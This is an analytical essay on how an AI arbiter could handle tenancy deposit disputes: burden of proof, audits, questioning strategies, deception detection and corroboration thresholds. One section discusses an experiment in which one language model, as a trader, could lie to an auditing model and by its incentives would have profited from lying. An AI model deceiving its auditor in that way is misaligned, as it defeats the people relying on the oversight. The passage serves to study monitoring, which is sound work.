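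### Who should find the evidence?

In an adversarial procedure, the parties gather and present the evidence, while in an inquisitorial one, the arbiter investigates. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, finds the adversarial procedure strictly better even when the arbiter is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. He attributes this to the burden of proof, which lets the arbiter learn something from a contest that neither side has clearly won.

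In a simple example, the plaster is equally likely to have been sound or loose. If it was sound, the landlord can prove it 80% of the time, and if it was loose, the tenant can prove it 30% of the time. When neither proves anything, the plaster was probably loose, because a landlord with sound plaster would usually have had proof. The arbiter should then decide for the tenant, and is wrong in 10% of all cases. If an investigator finds the truth 55% of the time, the average of the two parties' rates, and guesses otherwise, the error rate is 22.5%. If the arbiter instead puts the burden of proof on the tenant, the error rate is 35%, so the adversarial procedure is better than the investigator only if the burden is on the right party.

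Shin (1996), in a working paper with the same title, attributes the adversarial procedure's advantage to increasing returns to a party's information. In the example, raising the tenant's chance of finding proof from 30% to 40% changes nothing, while raising the landlord's from 80% to 90% halves the errors. In this simplified version, the adversarial procedure has no advantage when both parties are equally able to find proof.

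Assigning the burden of proof can also replace an inference that a model might fail to make. An operator could instruct the arbiter that the landlord has to prove when he last painted, because he is the one likely to have the invoice. The model would then only have to check whether he has proved it. But all the remaining errors in the example hurt honest landlords who have no proof.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) defends advocacy as a way to motivate people to look for evidence. If the arbiter can reward an investigator only according to the final decision, an investigator who finds one fact for each side may find that they cancel out, leaving the decision and the reward the same as if there had been no search. Two advocates, each rewarded when their own side wins, don't have this problem. The landlord and the tenant already have this incentive, because each of them wants the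 money.

Other models are less favorable to advocacy. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, find that one expert's search for evidence can discourage another's, so a decision maker may prefer to consult a single biased expert rather than several, even if the others are biased the opposite way. Unlike Dewatripont and Tirole, they don't let the decision maker promise payments that depend on the outcome. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare an arbiter who sees only each side's most favorable evidence with a neutral one who averages all the evidence, and find that neither is always better. When each side shows only its most favorable evidence, a landlord who can afford ten painters' quotes will probably have a more extreme one to show than a tenant who gets two.

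Emons and Fluet's model also includes the cost of distorted evidence. In it, letting an inquisitorial arbiter choose how many parties to hear works better when errors matter very little or a great deal. In between, letting the parties decide whether to present a case can be better.

### Which assumptions does a language model break?

Unravelling requires a suspicious arbiter, and language models often aren't suspicious. Competition between the parties can make up for this, but only if the arbiter reaches the right result once it has all the facts, which isn't guaranteed either. Xu found that model judges sometimes gave a one-sided verdict even after listing evidence for both sides. A tenant who expects the arbiter to overlook a photograph has less reason to look for it.

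Evidence is also easier to fake than the theory assumes. Image generators can produce a convincing photograph of cracked plaster, and a model that sees only the uploaded file may not be able to tell that it is fake. Evidence that a party can easily fake is close to an unverifiable claim. A photograph that the tenant sent to the landlord on moving day is much stronger, because the landlord has a copy too.

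### How often must the arbiter check?

An arbiter that can audit some claims can make lying unprofitable without checking them all. Let *V* be what a party gains from a lie that the arbiter accepts, *L* the penalty if the arbiter catches it, and *d* the probability of being caught. An honest claim gains nothing extra, so lying doesn't pay when:

(1 − *d*)*V* − *dL* ≤ 0, which means *d* ≥ *V* / (*V* + *L*)

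If the landlord claims 1,000 euros for a repair that cost 600, the gain from the false claim, *V*, is 400 euros. With a penalty of 1,200 euros, a 25% chance of being caught is enough to cancel the expected gain.

| Penalty for a lie worth 400 euros | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 0 euros | 100% |
| 200 euros | 67% |
| 400 euros | 50% |
| 1,200 euros | 25% |
| 3,600 euros | 10% |

The condition depends only on the ratio of *L* to *V*, so a penalty of three times the excess requires 25% whatever the size of the lie.

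The probability *d* is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the audit finds the lie. If audits catch 60% of lies, the arbiter has to audit about 42% of cases to raise *d* to 25%. If one in ten audits of honest landlords also leads to a wrongful penalty, honesty becomes less attractive, and the arbiter has to audit about 48% of cases. Honest landlords would then lose an average of 57 euros each to these penalties.

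A mediator can impose almost no penalty. If Adri discovers that a repair cost 600 euros, the landlord can withdraw his claim for 1,000 and negotiate from 600, as if he had been honest. *L* is therefore close to zero, and only near-certain detection would deter him. He might lose some credibility on his other claims, but if that cost him 200 euros, the mediator would still have to catch two lies in three to deter him. An arbitrator who can make a dishonest party pay the costs of the case can deter lying much more easily. Penalties could also be more effective against letting agents than against tenants, because an agent caught once could face closer checks on the next 50 claims.

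### If the arbiter can check only one claim

Audits take time, so it matters which claim the arbiter chooses to check. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who can check only one of two facts and cannot punish lies. Every speaker therefore says whatever would justify the request, and the listener tries only to make as few mistakes as possible.

Suppose the landlord claims damage in two rooms. The damage in each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000 euros, and the tenant should forfeit the deposit if the total is at least 1,000. The arbiter can inspect only one room. If it picks the room itself and rules for the landlord when the damage there is at least 500 euros, it will be wrong in a quarter of cases. If it lets the landlord choose the room and requires at least 667 euros of damage there, it will be wrong in a sixth of cases, and no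 other rule does better. The threshold is higher because the landlord will choose the worse room.

When one fact alone is uninformative, choosing at random which fact to check sometimes helps. In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to question only one. One witness's testimony can't help the judge assess this claim unless the lawyer first has to state what both will say. The judge then picks a witness by coin toss and accepts the claim if that witness confirms the lawyer's statement. But if a speaker claims that two facts match, and each could take any of three or more equally likely values, a random check doesn't help, and the listener can do no better than reject every request without checking.

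Glazer and Rubinstein also show that the best rule for two facts is wrong in at most a third of cases. If a third of all requests are justified, rejecting everything is wrong in a third of cases. Checking one of the two facts at random accepts every justified request and has a 50% chance of catching a speaker who has to lie about one fact. It is therefore wrong in at most half of the remaining two thirds of cases, which is also a third of the total.

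Random checks deter lying more effectively if the arbiter can impose penalties. If a file contains *n* claims, one of them false, and the arbiter checks one at random, it finds the lie with probability 1/*n*, assuming the check is reliable. By the audit condition, the penalty must be at least (*n* − 1) times the gain to deter the lie. With four claims and a lie worth 400 euros, that is 1,200 euros. A landlord can reduce his risk by padding the file with true but trivial claims, so the arbiter should pick at random only from the claims that affect the award.

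### Audits between language models

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tested audits with two copies of GPT-4.1. One acted as a trader who proposed financial positions, and the other as a risk manager who approved or rejected them. The trader knew the true risk and could attach up to four short claims in a fixed format, such as whether the risk was within the limit. The risk manager audited some proposals by comparing the claims with the truth. Each setting had 1,000 simulated proposals.

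Bańka and Chudziak derive the same audit condition as above but add the cost of writing a report. The table leaves out that cost and compares the detection rate each setting required with the share of approved proposals that broke the limits. Audits happened 30% of the time, so the chance of detection was at most 30%.

| Setting | Gain from a lie | Penalty | Detection needed | Approved proposals that broke the limits |
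|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| High temptation | 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| Strict punishment | 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

They conclude that the audits deterred lying even under high temptation. But by their own formula, lying had a higher expected reward than honesty in that setting, and a slightly higher one in the baseline. A trader that only followed its incentives would have lied in both, so the low rates probably have another cause. GPT-4.1 may have been reluctant to lie, or may not have worked out that lying would increase its reward. With the baseline rewards, fewer than 1% of approved proposals broke the limits even without audits.

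The finding that checking one claim works as well as checking four is also doubtful evidence of deterrence, because the single checks never found a fault. Full audits found one 26% of the time, so a single random check should have found one at least 6% of the time. Perhaps the single checks missed faults that appear only when the auditor compares two claims.

The experiment better shows the harm of penalizing missing evidence. In one condition, the trader could not attach claims, and the risk manager had to reject any proposal that was not comfortably within the limits. All the borderline proposals were acceptable, but the risk manager approved at most 9% of them. With claims attached, it approved more than 96%. An arbiter that always assumed the worst about missing evidence would likewise reject valid claims from tenants who never took a photograph.

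The simulation also supplied the true risk for every audit, but an arbiter in a dispute over a bedroom wall has no true answer to check against. It can audit only claims for which independent evidence exists, such as a painter's invoice, and a party who knows this can limit their lies to claims that can't be checked.

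## Do cross-questioning and corroboration rules expose one-sided accounts?

Questions make it harder for a party to escape audits by telling only uncheckable lies, or to leave out facts that hurt its case. Nobody can check a claim that the bedroom was "freshly painted", but a painter can confirm or deny that he did the work in a particular January. A landlord who has not mentioned the age of the paint has to answer, refuse or lie once the arbiter asks about it.

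### A procedure for the arbiter

An arbiter could work through a dispute in six steps:

1. List each party's factual claims, one to a line.
2. Mark the claims that the parties dispute and that affect the award. Add any fact on a standard checklist that neither party mentioned, such as the age of the paint.
3. Ask each party about the points the other raised and about the checklist facts, before either sees the other's evidence.
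4. Ask for details that somebody could check, such as a date, a painter's name or an invoice.
5. Show both parties all the answers and evidence, and let them reply.
6. Decide each disputed claim separately, using a burden of proof that the operator announced in advance.

Suppose the tenant has a photograph from moving day that shows yellow, flaking paint, and the landlord has to prove every part of his claim. If he lies about the paint, the arbiter might end up with this record:

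| Disputed fact | At stake | Landlord's answers | Tenant's answers | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The room was freshly painted when the tenant moved in | 1,400 euros | A painter did it that January; the landlord can't name him and has no invoice | Sends the photograph | Not proved |
| The plaster was sound before the tenant took down the shelf | 600 euros | Never examined it | Thinks it was loose, but has no message or photograph | The evidence doesn't settle it |

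The tenant gets back all 2,000 euros. If the rule had made the tenant prove that the plaster was loose, the landlord would keep 600. The operator should therefore announce the burden of proof before the parties file anything, so that they know which records to look for.

The landlord could also have admitted that the paint was ten years old, which would have reduced his claim to 600 euros, or he could have produced a false invoice from a cooperative painter. The procedure would expose the invoice as false only if somebody contacted the painter or found the photograph more convincing.

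### Will the model ask?

An operator can't rely on a language model to ask questions unprompted. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) tests models on requests that are missing key details. Two people judged 100 of these requests, and each thought at least 96% called for a question before an answer. Qwen3.5-27B, without an instruction to ask, did so in about 2% of cases. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the two people knew what was missing from seeing the complete request next to the vague one.

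Models may notice a gap and answer anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognised ambiguous questions but typically answered them more than 95% of the time. Claude models asked for clarification most often. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) gave reasoning models mathematical problems that lacked a premise or a goal. Even when explicitly told to ask for missing information, the models did so only about half the time, and less often on harder problems. When they did ask, their questions usually identified the gap accurately.

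If the main weakness is in deciding whether to ask questions, an ordinary program could make that decision instead of the model. It would block a verdict until both parties had received questions on every disputed claim and checklist item. A checklist of required evidence also worked well for the benefit claims in *Learning When Not to Decide*.

The operator should probably write the checklist too. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) found that GPT-4o and o3-mini asked mostly generic questions when planning a lesson, and that models without special training tended to ask about information they already had. In the deposit dispute, a question like "Can you tell me more about the condition of the room?" would let the landlord describe the broken plaster again. A Qwen model trained to seek missing information asked more specific questions, which human annotators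 preferred.

In all these tests, the missing information would have helped the user get a better answer, so nobody had a reason to hide it.

### Facts that a party would rather not mention

*RPS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates defendants who have a reason to leave facts out. It uses 2,000 cases based on Chinese criminal records, half of them with extra detail invented by a model. One model played a lawyer and another played the defendant, who had a list of favorable, neutral and unfavorable facts. The defendant was instructed to answer honestly when a question directly targeted an unfavorable fact, but could otherwise leave that fact out.

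The lawyer did worst without a questioning strategy. Wang and colleagues tried open questions, narrow questions about specific facts, follow-up questions about surrounding details, and questions that confronted the client with gaps in the story. By the end of the conversation, a small program that learned which strategy to use at each turn did better than all of them. In the more detailed cases, open questions started slowly but later did better than the other fixed strategies. Strategies that a language model made up during the conversation did worse than those from lawyers' interviewing manuals, which is another reason for experienced adjudicators to write an arbiter's questions.

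Wang and colleagues compared each thing the client said with the most similar fact in the file and averaged the similarities. This score doesn't directly measure how many hidden facts came out, because a client who repeated one true fact in every answer would score well. The result is therefore better evidence that targeted questions keep a conversation on the facts of the case than that they uncover all of them.

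The defendant's instructions also ruled out lying. The experiment is therefore relevant to a landlord who would rather not mention the old paint but won't deny it. Many parties are probably like him, since people often find a lie harder to justify to themselves than silence. The experiment provides no evidence about a landlord who has prepared a false answer.

### Answers that avoid the question

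A landlord can also reply without answering. If asked when he last painted, he might write, "The tenant never complained about the paint." *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) tested whether models understand such replies, using cross-examinations from three American criminal trials, including O. J. Simpson's. Three annotators labelled about 800 exchanges. They decided whether each answer helped the witness's side, hurt it, was neutral or committed the witness to nothing, and whether it was irrelevant, unclear or untruthful. Twelve models then did the same.

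The models were much better at spotting evasive answers than at judging whom those answers helped. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement with people averaged 0.80 on whether an answer was irrelevant, 0.52 on whether it was unclear, and only 0.14 on whom it helped. The annotators agreed with each other at 0.59 on that last question. The 0.80 overstates the models' ability to judge relevance, because most answers were relevant and a model that called all of them relevant would also have scored well.

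In one exchange, a prosecutor asked an expert witness how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert. The witness replied that in one case a court had rejected testimony that depended on his. The admission was damaging, though it came with an excuse. One model recognised the damage at first, but its reasoning changed direction several times and it decided that the answer had helped him. Models that reasoned at length generally did no better than those that didn't, and they were worse at recognising losses. Zheng and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer models may do better.

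An operator could avoid the weak point by giving the model a narrower task, such as checking whether the landlord's reply contains a date rather than whether it helps his case. If it doesn't, the system would repeat the question once and, if he still gave no date, record that. The burden of proof would then determine who loses on that point.

### Holding evidence back

Police interviewers can catch false answers by asking about a topic before revealing their evidence on it, a method called the strategic use of evidence. *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* gives the example of a suspect whom a security camera recorded in a shopping mall where a robbery took place. If the interviewer asks where the suspect was that day without mentioning the recording, an innocent person will usually mention the mall, while a guilty one tends to avoid or deny it. *Police officers'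 use of evidence to elicit admissions* explains that if the interviewer reveals the recording at the start, a guilty suspect can make up a story that fits it.

In a Swedish experiment, 82 police trainees interviewed 82 mock suspects, some lying and some telling the truth. Trainees who had learned the method correctly judged whether a suspect was lying 85% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, review the later research and consider this by far the most promising method that relies on human interviewers. Guilty mock suspects contradicted the evidence much more when the interviewer revealed it late and gradually.

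Step 3 of the procedure uses the same idea. If the landlord sees the photograph of yellow paint first, he can say that he painted the room two years before the tenant arrived, in a cream colour that aged badly. If he hasn't seen it, he may say that he painted the room that January. *Verbal Lie Detection* reports that interviewers got the clearest differences between liars and truth tellers when they moved from vague hints to specific evidence. The arbiter could therefore reveal the photograph in stages. It might first mention that it has some information about the paint, then say that there is a photograph, and then show it.

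The arbiter can delay showing the landlord the photograph, but must give the landlord a chance to answer it before the decision. This order would work with separate private interviews, like those that Dyspute.ai's Adri holds, but not if each side reads the other's file before writing anything.

The method works only if the arbiter has evidence that is independent of the person answering and that they don't expect. In the deposit dispute, it fails if the tenant emailed the photograph to the landlord on moving day. The evidence also has to be correct. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* describes research that links false evidence to false confessions. An arbiter that tells a hesitant tenant "the records show that the plaster was sound", when only the landlord has said so, could push the tenant into conceding 600 euros.

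Brennen and Magnussen point out that innocent participants also gave answers that contradicted what the interviewer knew, so a contradiction is a reason to investigate, not proof of a lie. For example, a tenant might honestly remember complaining in March when the message is from April.

### Rehearsed lies

Liars prepare for the questions they expect, so unexpected questions can expose them. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* describes an experiment in which interviewers questioned pairs of people separately. Lying pairs agreed with each other as much as honest pairs did on questions they could have anticipated, but less on unexpected ones, such as where things were in a room. Interviewers could use this difference to classify 60% to 80% of people correctly.

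An arbiter could likewise ask the landlord and his painter separately where the furniture stood while the painter worked. But if they answer in writing, the landlord has time to phone the painter or have a chatbot invent consistent details. A live interview would keep the questions a surprise, though it would be harder for people who speak hesitantly or in a second language. A letting agent who handles 50 disputes a year will soon know every question on a fixed checklist. An operator could use fixed questions to find omissions and vary the follow-up questions to test the answers.

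### Can a model tell who is lying?

There is only poor evidence that a model can tell which of two accounts is a lie just by reading them, though this approach would be quicker. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 700 statements that included hotel reviews, court testimony and denials of cheating. The models were correct about 54.5% of the time, which is also typical of people.

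Markowitz and Levine also gave the models material from seven theories of deception. Accuracy didn't improve, but the models' suspicion varied widely with the theory. They classified 88% of statements as true when given a theory that people are honest by default, but only 32% when given the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people give more checkable details. Similarly, when Cheng and colleagues asked models to be more critical of narrators on Reddit, the instruction mostly changed how many people the models blamed.

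*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that models given simple instructions tended to call statements truthful, and that larger models were not notably more accurate. It suggests that the models may judge whether a statement is plausible instead of whether its author means to deceive. Models that judge this way could miss rehearsed lies, which are designed to be plausible.

Programs trained specifically to detect lies do better. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) estimates the overall accuracy of 3,653 such programs from 25 years of research at 74.4% when half the statements are lies. Large language models were no more accurate than older techniques. Only 12% of the reports it covers used statements whose truth the researchers could verify, and 64% dealt with outright fabrication, so the results provide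 little evidence about omissions or half-truths.

Even 74% accuracy would be too low for an arbiter. Suppose 200 of 1,000 accounts contain a lie, and the program correctly classifies 74% of both honest and dishonest accounts. It flags 148 dishonest accounts but also 208 honest ones, so 58% of the people it accuses are telling the truth. Making the program stricter or more lenient reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Brennen and Magnussen give figures for this tradeoff in a method where trained people score statements for signs of real memory. If the method were set to catch 95% of lies, it would also reject 75% of true statements, and if it were set to reject only 1% of true statements, it would catch fewer than 9% of lies.

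Markowitz and Levine cite a result that looks much better, from research by Miah and colleagues in which GPT-4o correctly judged whether testimony from real trials was truthful almost 80% of the time. But Loconte and colleagues note that researchers working with trial transcripts sometimes infer who lied from the judge's decision. A model that matches those labels may be predicting verdicts, including the courts' prejudices, rather than detecting lies.

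The verifiability approach is more useful as a reason to ask for details than as a way to classify people. Brennen and Magnussen report that, across 28 comparisons, truth tellers gave more checkable details than liars, but Loconte and colleagues calculate that counting these details would identify liars only about 60% of the time. An arbiter learns much more by checking a detail, for example by phoning the painter a landlord named, than by noticing that it was given.

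### How much support should a claim need?

Under a corroboration rule, a contested claim counts only if something independent of the claimant supports it. The operator must decide how much support to require. In the invented cases below, three independent items could support each claim, such as a dated photograph, an invoice and a neighbour's statement. A person with good records has each item for 60% of their true claims, and a person with few records has each for 30%. Each item has a 10% chance of appearing to support a false claim, perhaps because the neighbour is mistaken or the invoice was for another room.

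If *s* is the chance of having each item, a claim meets a one-item rule with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)³, a two-item rule with probability 3*s*²(1 − *s*) + *s*³, and a three-item rule with probability *s*³.

| Items required | False claims accepted | True claims rejected, good records | True claims rejected, few records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| One | 27% | 6% | 34% |
| Two | 3% | 35% | 78% |
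| Three | 0.1% | 78% | 97% |

If half of all claims are false, and the true ones come equally from both groups, a one-item rule gets 24% of claims wrong and a two-item rule gets 30% wrong. The two-item rule is better only if more than 60% of claims are false, or if the operator considers accepting a false claim more than 1.5 times as bad as rejecting a true one.

An arbiter could weigh everything together instead of counting items. If wrongly accepting a claim does harm *A* and wrongly rejecting it does harm *R*, the arbiter should accept the claim when its probability of being true is at least:

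*A* / (*A* + *R*)

If accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one are equally harmful, the threshold for accepting a claim is 50%, roughly the standard in ordinary civil cases. If accepting a false claim is four times as bad, as it might be for an accusation of fraud, the threshold is 80%. Such a threshold is more flexible than a corroboration rule, and it could accept a neutral neighbour's word without a document. But it depends on the model's estimate of how likely the claim is to be true, which wording, tone and dialect can distort. An operator can enforce a corroboration rule with a simple program, and a landlord can't get around it by sounding confident.

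### Who loses by a stricter rule

The table shows how strict rules hurt honest people with few records. Under the one-item rule, they lose 34% of their true claims, compared with 6% for people with good records. Tenants who pay in cash, have no written lease or have lost a phone are likely to be in this group, while letting agents routinely take photographs, keep invoices and fill in inspection forms.

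An operator could help people with few records by accepting many kinds of support, such as a message to a friend or a cash withdrawal on the right day. It could also require documents only from the party who would normally have them, so that the landlord needs an invoice but the tenant can rely on a statement from a flatmate. The requirement should depend on the party's role and not on their excuses for missing documents, because otherwise a dishonest landlord could gain by throwing away his invoices.

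### Two documents, one source

Corroboration rules fail if the arbiter counts copies as independent evidence. Under the two-item rule, a dishonest party with one misleading item can copy it into a second document. If the arbiter counts both, it accepts 27% of false claims, the same as under the one-item rule, instead of 3%. Honest parties who don't make copies still have to meet the two-item rule.

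Evidence that seems to corroborate a claim may only repeat it. A builder's letter saying that a room had fresh paint may repeat what the landlord told the builder, and a web page that the landlord planted also comes from him. For each item, the arbiter could ask how its author learned the fact, and count it only if the author could have known without the claimant. A letter from a builder who saw the wet paint would count, while one from a builder who saw the room two years later would count only as evidence of its condition at that time.

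### When to make no finding

An arbiter that applies a burden of proof can make an award without deciding every fact. When neither side has a record of the plaster, the arbiter can rule without declaring that the tenant lied about it.

Sending the case to a human makes sense when a person can obtain information the model can't. A person who only reads the same two accounts will probably do no better, since people are barely better than chance at spotting lies. Brennen and Magnussen describe an experiment in which a program classified true and false plans correctly 69% of the time, and accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule it. A human arbitrator should therefore receive the unresolved question and the power to investigate, rather than a score for each party's honesty.

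For the plaster, this could mean sending a builder to examine what is left of the wall. If the visit would cost more than the parties want to spend on a 600-euro question, the arbiter has to decide it by the burden of proof.
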